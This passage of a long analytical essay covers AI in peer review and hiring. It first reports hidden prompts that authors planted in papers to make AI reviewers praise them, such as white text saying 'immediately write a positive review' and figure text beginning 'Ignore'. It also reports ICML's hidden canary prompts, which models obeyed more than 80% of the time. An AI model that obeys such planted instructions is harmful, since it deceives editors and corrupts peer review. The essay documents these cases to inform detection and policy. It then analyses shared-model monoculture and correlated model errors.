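The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned about the hidden prompts after choosing the papers for the 2025 meeting. In a statement added to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, they called the prompts scientific misconduct, even though reviewers were forbidden to use language models. They compared submitting such a paper to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers and reported the authors to the conference's board, but didn't reject the papers, because the meeting was about a week away.

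The rules for 2026 are much harsher. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, one hidden prompt is grounds for rejecting every paper by the same author, even if the co-authors knew nothing about it. ICLR, another conference, treats an author's hidden prompt as attempted collusion and holds the reviewer responsible for whatever the model writes.

ICML then used the same trick against its reviewers, as *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes. The organisers hid instructions in every submitted PDF telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. They caught 506 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to, and removed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Many of these reviewers had also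 submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 papers as punishment.

This was in effect a large field test of hidden text. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. Changing a review's verdict is a bigger request than adding two phrases to it, so authors who attempt it should expect less success than the organisers had. However, the organisers caught only reviewers who pasted the whole file into a model and copied out its answer.

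Many more reviewers use language models in some way. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of surveyed ICML reviewers who were banned from using them admitted breaking the ban. The survey had 1,486 respondents out of more than 17,000 reviewers, and some of the 22.5% may only have wanted help with their wording. The conference had also randomly assigned some reviewers to either the ban or a policy that allowed limited use. Which policy they were assigned made almost no difference to scores or decisions, but the experiment did not test what happens when a paper contains a hidden request for praise.

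NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, copied ICML's method for its 2026 meeting. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how one reviewer, Sören Auer, saw the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word document. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, then withdrew the rejection after finding a similar prompt in a second paper. The organisers now tell reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the authors. Authors' own prompts are therefore harder to police, because a reviewer who finds a hidden instruction can no longer be sure whether the authors or the organisers added it.

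Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. They found good evidence that authors manipulate AI reviewers and that conferences respond, but much less evidence about how authors then adapt to the new rules.

At least some of them have carried on. In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics journal paper because it contained hidden prompts. One included an instruction for the model to "immediately write a positive review", according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher reports that the authors admitted adding the text to the data availability statement of a revised version, in white one-point letters. Lin's search in July 2025 had found no hidden prompts in published journal papers.

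Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026) describes a second case, in a preprint on SSRN, a site where Lin had also found no cases. The text was hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found it by searching the file for the word "Ignore". The journal version didn't contain the text box, which fits Lin's warning that authors can remove hidden text before they publish.

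Authors can manipulate AI reviewers without hidden text. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording only the visible abstract raised AI reviewers' scores by about a point out of ten, for roughly $1 and five minutes' work per paper. A search for white text won't find this, and an editor would struggle to tell it from ordinary rewriting.

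## What a shared model does to decisions when nobody cheats

A shared model changes who gets hired even if every applicant is honest. Employers competing for the same people may each get more accurate assessments of applicants from a shared model than from their own staff, but they then all make the same mistakes. Most of the research on this trade-off is mathematical, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

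### Two firms and one shared ranking

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The two evaluators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the available candidate it ranks highest.

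One standard formula for a noisy ranking, the Mallows model, is:

probability of a ranking = φ^(−d) / Z

Here d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, φ is a number above 1 that measures accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, Ana is worth 100 to either firm, Ben 50 and Carl 0. The firms' own evaluators have a φ of 2, so each extra pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. These evaluators put Ana first 57% of the time. The shared ranking has a φ of 2.2 and puts her first 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

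| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 64.1 | 61.9 |

A firm hires better people if it uses the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and average 61.9, although they would have averaged 62.1 if both had kept their less accurate evaluators.

The shared ranking raises the average for a firm that hires first from 71.4 to 73.9. If both firms use it, the one that hires second has to take the second name on the list, since the first is gone, and it averages 50. With its own evaluator it would average 51.3, because an independent ranking often puts someone else first, and a ranking's first choice tends to be better than its second. A firm gains more from sharing when it hires first than it loses when it hires second, so sharing is worthwhile for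 each firm.

But a firm that adopts the shared ranking also harms its rival, because it takes the best candidate more often. A firm that hires second with its own evaluator averages 52.7 if its rival also used its own evaluator, and 51.3 if its rival used the shared ranking. Neither firm has a reason to consider this harm. The two firms would have the highest average, 62.7, if only one used the shared ranking, but the other would then want to switch to it too.

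Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen however accurate the evaluators are, if two conditions hold. One is that when two independent rankings have different first choices, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with a shared ranking exactly as accurate as the evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking would rather use its own evaluator. As the shared ranking becomes more accurate, the firm reaches a point where it is indifferent between the two. If both firms use the shared ranking at that point, each does only as well as it would by using its own evaluator while its rival used the shared ranking. By the second condition, each would do better if neither used it. If the ranking is slightly more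 accurate than that, both firms strictly prefer to use it, but together they still hire worse people than if both used their own evaluators.

The first condition also implies, oddly, that a single employer's hiring committee that needs two people may do better to hire its first choice, then meet another day and rank the remaining candidates from scratch.

The loss is usually small. In the example with Ana, Ben and Carl, sharing hurts hiring only if the shared ranking's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Above that range, the ranking is accurate enough to improve hiring overall. Below it, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking would rather keep its own evaluator. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, the loss is about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551.

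The conditions can also fail. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard description of noisy rankings, sharing makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan even found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy. So a more accurate tool for each firm does not guarantee better hiring overall, but this effect poses little risk to an employer choosing a much more accurate model.

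### A market with many firms

The case for independent evaluators can be much stronger when there are many firms. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg model a market with fewer jobs than applicants. Each applicant has a true value, which firms see only with noise, and applicants differ at random in which firms they prefer. Peng and Garg look for a stable outcome, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they got.

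In their market, this means that every firm has the same pass mark, and each applicant takes the job they like best among the firms where they pass. An applicant of true value v therefore gets a job if:

- with a shared model, v + X > P
- with m independent firms, v + (the largest of X₁, X₂, … Xₘ) > P′

The Xs are the errors in the firms' estimates, and P and P′ are the pass marks. P′ is higher than P because applicants have m chances to impress someone but the number of jobs is the same.

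A system that rewards each applicant's luckiest score can add little noise when there are many firms. If errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, as in one of Peng and Garg's simulations, and there are 25 firms, nearly everyone's luckiest error is close to +0.5. The largest of 25 errors has a standard deviation of about 0.04, compared with 0.29 for a single error. Almost every applicant gets about the same boost, so the applicants with the best top scores are nearly always the best applicants.

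Without a shared model, as the number of firms grows, the chance of getting a job approaches 100% for every applicant good enough to deserve one and zero for everyone else, even if the firms exchange no information. If the firms share a model, the noise stays the same however many firms there are.

This result requires light-tailed noise, such as the bell curve, in which very large errors are sufficiently rare. If they are more common, the noise is heavy-tailed and the conclusion reverses. In *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) show that under heavy-tailed noise, with enough firms, every applicant has the same chance of a job regardless of ability, because an applicant's best score depends mostly on whether some firm greatly overrated them. They compare this way of selecting applicants to judging students by their best test result instead of their average,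 which works only if freak results are rare.

Neither result shows which kind of noise real employers have. A reader who scores résumés out of 100 against written criteria can't make an enormous error, so light-tailed noise seems more plausible there. An investor who guesses what a start-up will be worth in ten years can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Peng and Garg also tested the idea with simple prediction programs in place of random noise. They treated 13,593 people in Texas records as job applicants and had each program predict, from only two facts about a person, who earned more than a certain amount. Five imaginary firms, with 1,000 jobs each, used either five different programs or the same one. In 47 of 50 trials, the firms picked more high earners with five different programs than they did when they all shared any one of those programs. With Californian data this happened in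 only 19 of 50 trials, though in 44 the firms did better with different programs than they did on average with a shared one. Peng and Garg suspect that the errors in the Californian data were not light-tailed enough.

Successful applicants do better with a shared model. Anyone who passes at one firm passes at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. When firms decide independently, an applicant may pass only at the ninth firm on their list. In all 50 Texas trials, successful applicants got jobs they ranked higher, on average, when the firms shared a program.

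Strong applicants whom the shared model underrates get no job, though with many independent firms and light-tailed noise they would almost certainly have found one somewhere. Weaker applicants whom the model overrates get those jobs instead. Some strong applicants therefore have a better chance of getting their favourite job but a worse chance of getting any job.

Firms can also rely on a shared model only partly, and to different degrees for different groups of applicants. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that more correlated rankings make the outcome more efficient for applicants, but that inequality can grow if firms' rankings are more correlated for one group than for another. This is a reason to check a shared model's effects on each group, even where its average effect is good.

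### A limit on the loss when firms choose freely

Peng and Garg compare a market where every firm must use the same model with one where each uses its own. Real firms can often choose whether to share a model, and a firm has a reason to look for good applicants if its rivals all overlook the same ones.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos proved a limit on how much firms can lose in total when each chooses for itself. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the two-firm study.) The price of anarchy is the best total the firms could achieve together, divided by their total in the worst equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its own choice. It is at most 2 for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, so self-interested firms in equilibrium always get at least half of the best possible total.

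The proof compares the equilibrium with the best arrangement. It sorts the people hired in the best arrangement by whether they are still available in the equilibrium when the same firm's turn comes.

1. If the unavailable people account for at least half of the best total, other firms have already hired them, so the equilibrium total is at least half of the best.
2. Otherwise, the available people account for more than half. Each firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement, and would on average do at least as well as hiring its available person. Since no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

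The second step relies on a condition called stochastic consistency. Roughly, this means that for any two candidates, however everyone else is ranked, the better one is at least as likely to be placed ahead of the other as behind. The Mallows model and ordinary bell-curve noise both meet this condition.

The limit of 2 can't be improved. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a huge pool with only two valuable candidates, one worth 1 and the other slightly less. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and everyone else in random order. Another puts both valuable candidates near the top without distinguishing between them. If all the firms use the first ranking, they hire the best candidate but almost certainly miss the other, whereas with the second they would hire both. Yet when there are many firms, each prefers the first ranking.

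In that example, the best arrangement is also a monoculture, but one where the firms all share a different ranking. The loss occurs because each firm chooses what suits itself, and a rule against sharing would not necessarily prevent it.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that a freely chosen monoculture can do only modest harm. Their result allows half the value to be lost, which is more than modest, though they point out that the loss is much smaller outside contrived cases, and the two-firm examples support this. The limit also assumes that no candidate has negative value. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's two-firm study, a bad hire can cost more than they produce, and the firms' total value can go from positive to negative.

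Bias weakens the guarantee. If a ranking puts the better of two candidates ahead at least (1 − δ) times as often as behind, under the same conditions, the limit becomes:

price of anarchy ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

If δ is 0.5, firms might get only a fifth of the best total. With no restriction on bias, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms. None of this applies if firms have no real choice, for example because every recruiting product they can buy contains the same model.

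### One model that averages many evaluators

Independent evaluators do well in Peng and Garg's market because there are many of them, each with separate information. A shared model could use all of that information too. Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in each firm's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three systems:

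- **Ordinary monoculture:** all firms use one noisy estimate of each candidate.
- **Polyculture:** each firm uses its own estimate.
- **Averaged monoculture:** all firms use the average of the estimates that the separate firms would have made.

The comparison covered firms hiring in turn and firms hiring at the same time, for various numbers of firms. The averaged monoculture always hired the best people, polyculture came a close second, and ordinary monoculture was somewhat further behind.

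Averaging reduces noise within one organisation for the same reason. If k estimates have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√k, which is 0.1 for 25 firms. People chosen by a single estimate are, on average, 89% as far above the typical candidate as the best possible choices would be. For people chosen by an average of 25 estimates, the figure is 99.5%. Polyculture has the same 25 estimates, but each firm uses only its own.

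How one model compares with many evaluators depends partly on how much information goes into the model. A fair test of a shared model against 200 readers would also include a model that draws on all 200 readers.

Averaging removes only the errors that evaluators don't share. If the errors of any two firms had a correlation of 0.3, the average of 25 estimates would have an error of about 0.29, instead of 0.1 with independent errors, and adding more firms would hardly reduce it. Hedden and Raghavan point out that correlated errors also weaken polyculture, because several firms then overlook the same person.

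Cost is a more practical problem. An employer that has to ask 25 hiring managers about every candidate has saved nothing by building a model. Hedden and Raghavan accept that averaging may be infeasible for this reason. It may also not be worth collecting every kind of evidence that separate firms would have used, such as one firm's personality test and another's search of social media. A model trained on many managers' past scores would be cheaper, but it would add errors, and its training data would not include what the managers would have noticed in a new case.

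### Does a shared model shut the same people out?

A shared model that improves hiring on average can still misjudge some people. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that these people have a serious complaint. A single employer who rejects good candidates for a silly reason is foolish but doesn't usually wrong them, because they can apply elsewhere. If every employer uses a model with the same silly rule, the same people lose access to a whole field of work. A harm that large needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even if a rule makes money for employers, that may not be enough to justify the harm.

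The argument applies even when the excluded people don't share a race or sex. Creel (2025) stresses in *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion* that human decision-makers usually make different mistakes, while someone judged repeatedly by the same model may be wrongly rejected each time. Different models trained on the same data can have this effect too.

One possible remedy is to randomize some decisions. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that fairness often requires some randomness when there isn't enough of a good for everyone who deserves it, particularly when it is unclear who deserves it most.

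Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared model doesn't leave more people without jobs. If 100 candidates apply to 90 firms with one job each, ten people go without under any system. Being rejected by the first firm also doesn't mean being rejected by all of them, even if they share a ranking. Once the first firm hires the top candidate, its second choice becomes the next firm's first choice.

Under polyculture, a candidate can come second in all 90 rankings and still get no job, if each firm prefers a different person. Being left jobless therefore doesn't require ranking in the bottom ten on every list, which would be extremely unlikely.

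They also doubt that a shared model would exclude the same people year after year. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. One firm ranks them A, B, C and the other C, B, A, so A and C are hired and B is not. If both rankings reverse the next year, B still isn't hired. If the firms shared one ranking and it reversed, the candidate ranked last in the first year would be ranked first in the second.

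A defender of Creel and Hellman could say that polyculture at least gives everyone a chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that candidates differ in merit, so they may not all be entitled to a chance. Even if they are, a certain outcome can be closer to fair than a lottery. If one candidate ought to have a 90% chance of a job and another 10%, giving the job to the first for certain is closer to those odds than tossing a coin.

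This reply holds only if the number of places is fixed. Suppose instead that lenders approve everyone who reaches a set score, and that each lender wrongly rejects 10% of good borrowers. Five lenders with independent errors would all reject the same good borrower in one case in 100,000, while five lenders sharing a model would do so in one case in ten.

Independent lenders also help bad borrowers, just as 20 separate readers helped the weak candidate who needed to fool only one of them. Hedden and Raghavan would call the comparison with a shared model unfair, because the independent lenders make more loans in total. They think the money available for lending is roughly fixed. A fixed total seems less certain for loans than for jobs, and nothing similar limits how many defendants a court can release on bail. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice and medicine to future research.

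Their reply also depends on each person taking only one place. That usually holds for jobs, but one person can attend 20 interviews. If 20 firms each interview the top 50 of 1,000 applicants on a shared ranking, the same 50 people get all 1,000 interviews. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, about 640 people would get at least one interview.

This can also reduce the number of jobs filled. If those 20 firms want ten people each, they have 200 vacancies but have interviewed only 50 people, so at least 150 jobs stay empty until they interview again. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies this kind of congestion and how firms should change whom they interview to avoid it. Hedden and Raghavan accept such congestion as a small exception to their claim about the number of jobs.

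Finally, the two sides disagree about whether serious consideration is valuable in itself. Creel thinks applicants never had a chance at the job if software removed them before any human looked at them. Hedden and Raghavan compare these applicants to a sports team that misses the playoffs, which still had a chance when the season began. They accept that an interview can be useful practice or encouragement, but think getting past the software is worth little to someone who never hears about it and doesn't get the job.

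Hedden and Raghavan's argument about who ends up with a job is persuasive when vacancies are fixed and firms keep looking until they fill them. They haven't answered Creel and Hellman on cases where the number of places isn't fixed, or where the harm is losing every interview. Screening data alone can't settle the dispute. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found that one vendor's software recommended rejecting some people everywhere they applied, and that this happened more often than chance would predict. Their finding doesn't show how many people were left without work.

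A shared model can also change who is left out, even when the number of people left out is fixed. In Peng and Garg's market with light-tailed noise, the same number of people go without a job under either system, but more of them deserved one under the shared model.

### Too little exploration

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to uniform decisions may be that they limit learning, which is close to John Kay's objection. An employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them. If a shared model underrates self-taught programmers, nobody hires any, so there is no evidence to correct the mistake. If 200 people had read the applications instead, a few would probably have taken the risk of hiring one.

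Computer scientists study this problem with imaginary slot machines, called bandits, that pay out at different, unknown rates. A player learns about a machine only by playing it. Playing the machine that looks best is called exploitation, and trying one the player knows less about is called exploration. A player who only exploits may have bad luck with the best machine early on and never return to it.

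Hedden and Raghavan's version has two machines and 1,000 players, who arrive one at a time and choose whichever machine has paid out more on average so far. Under monoculture, each player sees every earlier result, while under polyculture the players are split into groups and see only their own group's results. At the end, an observer combines all the results and names the better machine. The observer was right more often under polyculture, and made fewer errors as the number of groups increased. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that polyculture always has this advantage if the game goes on long enough.

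Suppose each group has a 20% chance of giving up on the better machine for good. If there is only one group, society stops learning about that machine 20% of the time, but four independent groups would all give up only 0.16% of the time.

Hiring differs from slot machines because two firms can't hire the same person. If all firms share a ranking, most of them still have to hire someone below the top candidate, which forces some exploration. To see if this was enough, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Firms that decided separately still chose better people than firms with an ordinary shared model, and produced better evidence about who the best candidates were.

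An averaged shared model, which started with the separate firms' combined information, chose much better people than either alternative and was about as good as polyculture at producing evidence. However, the simulation let every firm see how the others' hires performed, which real firms rarely disclose.

A shared model can also explore deliberately. One well-known method, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each candidate's estimated quality, and the bonus is larger when there is less evidence about that kind of candidate. Hedden and Raghavan cite a test on a Fortune 500 company's interview and hiring data, in which this method selected a more demographically diverse group than methods that picked the candidates with the highest estimates.

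A firm that hires a candidate whose performance is hard to predict bears the loss if the hire goes badly, while every user of the shared model benefits from what the model learns. Each firm would therefore prefer to let the others explore. Large online platforms such as Netflix and LinkedIn do experiment on their users, who mostly put up with it, but a poor film recommendation harms a viewer much less than a poor hire harms an employer.

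Some exploration may happen anyway, if employers want different things or some managers ignore the model's advice. But a language model that scores résumés doesn't learn from an employer's hires unless someone records how those hires performed and uses the results to change the model or its instructions.

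## How similar the errors of different models are

The case for separate evaluators depends on their making different mistakes. Twenty firms that don't want to share a model can buy from different suppliers, but those suppliers build similar programs and train them on much of the same public text. Their models make many of the same mistakes. It is difficult to tell how many of these come from the models' similarity, because even dissimilar models can fail on the same hard question.

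### Measuring shared errors

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time.

A different measure compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often this would happen by chance. Accurate models agree a lot just because both are usually right, so the measure has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from this formula:

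k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of questions. An employer that uses one model to check the other would then miss 55% of the first model's mistakes, instead of the 10% expected if their errors were independent.

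Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

With a larger group, researchers can multiply the models' error rates to estimate how often all of them would be wrong together if their errors were independent, then compare that with how often it happens. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did this for nine AI judges and 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of these unanimous mistakes came from overusing the label "contradiction".

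If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the group is worth this many independent judges:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For the nine judges, r was 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 here.

### Models from different suppliers

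Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 of them, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, against a third by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

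Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but on Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was 13.5 points higher, whoever made them. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the two effects were closer in size.

Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy, compared only models from different developers, and found the same trend: models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. An employer that buys the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore get errors that are less independent than if it had bought mediocre models.

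Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score real résumés against job descriptions, and used the scores to simulate hiring. The simulated firms hired the best people, according to human ratings, when they used the latest models from five companies. Randomly chosen models made less similar errors, but their lower accuracy outweighed that benefit.

In another simulation, up to 20 firms offered the same job and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If all the firms shared one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none. When the 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore avoided most of the exclusion caused by sharing one, but still excluded far more applicants than independent decisions would. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

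All these models are old by now, but newer studies also find that a model's vendor is a poor predictor of how it will fail. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the failures of two agents that run on the same model. Switching one agent to a different model reduced the association in all six comparisons. It made no consistent difference whether the new model came from the same vendor, though the study tried only one replacement of each kind.

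*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Judges built from the same Qwen model, trained identically except for the random starting point, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. The average correlation between different models was 0.24, about two-thirds as high.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 fairly small open models 529 questions requiring rough numerical estimates. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula above, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models are equivalent to only 1.65. They did not detect greater similarity between the errors of models from the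 same family than between those of other models.

Some pairs of models can be useful exceptions to the average. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a Claude model and a Gemini model had almost unrelated errors on 62 tasks (a correlation of 0.12), while a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. An employer can't identify a pair with such unrelated errors from a list of suppliers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how the models behave and checking the result against the failures that matter to the user.

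### People rejected everywhere they apply

Research on shared errors in decisions about people predates employers' access to today's language models. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani 2022) used the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. The paper proposed that outcomes are more homogeneous when decision-makers share components, such as training data. In its tests, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, more for individuals than for groups. The results for sharing a large general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

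*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined whether systems already in use all fail the same people, which separate error rates for each system can't show. It found more people whom every system failed than would be expected if the systems' errors were independent. Most improvements to individual models did not significantly reduce the number of these people.

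The best hiring data come from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications made by 3.4 million people between late 2018 and the end of 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current workers in that job from random people in the pymetrics database. Most employers therefore used different models from the same vendor, though 42 of the models served more than one employer.

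The models recommended rejecting 10% of the people who applied for four jobs from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten jobs from all ten. The 4% is only about 21 people, since 522 people applied for exactly ten jobs.

Bommasani and colleagues compared how often applicants were rejected from every job they applied for with a baseline for independent decisions. For a person who applied for three jobs, the baseline is the chance that three random people, each applying for one of those jobs, would all be rejected. If every job had the average rejection rate of 42%, the baseline would be about 3% for four jobs and 0.02% for ten. The study used each job's actual rate, and the observed figures exceeded the baseline for every number of applications.

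In a simulation that ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. People apply for far fewer jobs than that, so Bommasani and colleagues then limited each applicant to models that had screened people with similar application histories. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

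These results show that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but not that the models were wrong about them. The baseline treats applicants for the same job as interchangeable, although they differ in ability. Suppose employers make errors independently, but each rejects the stronger half of applicants 20% of the time and the weaker half 64% of the time. The average rejection rate is still 42%, but 8.5% of people who apply for four jobs are rejected from all four, close to the 10% that Bommasani and colleagues observed. People who get a job may also stop applying, so those who reach ten applications may be weaker than average.

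Bommasani and colleagues support their baseline with an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere they applied closely matched what would be expected if the companies decided independently. In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a Stanford HAI article for a general audience, Bommasani and his co-authors write that the contrast suggests applicants are more likely to be shut out when one vendor dominates an industry.

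But Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants whom every company would reject. A better comparison would follow real applicants through several vendors' systems and check how well the rejected ones could have done the work. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

Different models can also share errors through their inputs. For example, pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Someone who played badly because of a headache could therefore have that result counted in every application during that time. Interviews at ten separate firms would have given the same person ten chances to do better.

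### When people copy the model

Models can also make people's errors more alike. Suppose the employer keeps its 200 readers but shows each of them the model's score first. Each reader then gives a weight of w to the model's score and 1 − w to their own judgment. If the model's errors and the readers' own errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between two readers' errors is:

r = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

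If each person gives the model a quarter of the weight in their decisions, the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, but it rises to 0.5 at half the weight and 0.9 at three-quarters. If the 200 people defer to the model enough, the employer still pays all of them but gets the shared errors of a single model.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, to test whether models share biases and whether human forecasters had absorbed them. GPT-4o and older versions of Claude and Gemini all overestimated the chance of a "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

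That correlation overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because Spiro measured every error against the same outcome. If two people both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their forecasts are both 50 points too low when it lands heads and 50 points too high when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of 1, though neither person made a mistake.

We can roughly estimate how much of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors comes from unpredictable events. The website's combined human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models. If all of this human error came from unpredictable events, those events alone would give the models' errors a correlation of about 0.5. To reach 0.77, the rest of their errors would also need a correlation of about 0.5. That is still high, but a second model would help more than if the correlation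 were 0.77.

To test whether people had copied the models, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for the move towards the truth, the human forecasts closed about 2% of their original gap with the models (plausible range −3% to 7%). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of about 2%.

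The test was also easy for people to pass. The later forecasts were made soon after the start of February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and nobody could yet use the models that Spiro tested. Metaculus forecasters were more accurate than those models, so they had little reason to defer to the models anyway. The result is weak evidence about a manager in 2026 who sees an AI score beside every résumé.

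Before ChatGPT's release, people overestimated the likelihood of events on roughly the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both were about 25 points too high on average. Spiro infers that models learned these biases from human writing. That is plausible, but there were only 16 technology questions, and an unusual run of outcomes would have made people and models look biased in the same direction. After ChatGPT's release, the correlation fell to −0.28, though the change was not statistically significant.

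### Are the questions just hard?

Even independent models will fail together more often than the simple baseline predicts if some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 5% of easy questions wrong and 45% of hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of both. Each model is wrong 25% of the time, so the baseline predicts that both will be wrong on 6.25% of questions, but they will both be wrong on 10.25%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.21, although the only connection between them is the difficulty of the questions.

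Kim and colleagues accept that their measures don't handle this. They also point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models might choose the same one for sensible reasons.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) shows how much adjusting for question difficulty can matter. On a set of 27,842 questions, the median chance-adjusted agreement between models was 0.498. After the difficulty adjustment, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. A further test of ten models on 1,500 new questions found a small remaining dependence of 0.068. This is one small study, and only about 4% of the possible model pairs in the larger dataset had enough questions in common to compare.

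*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* gives stronger support for the objection, because it reanalyses the same leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. It uses a standard model from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

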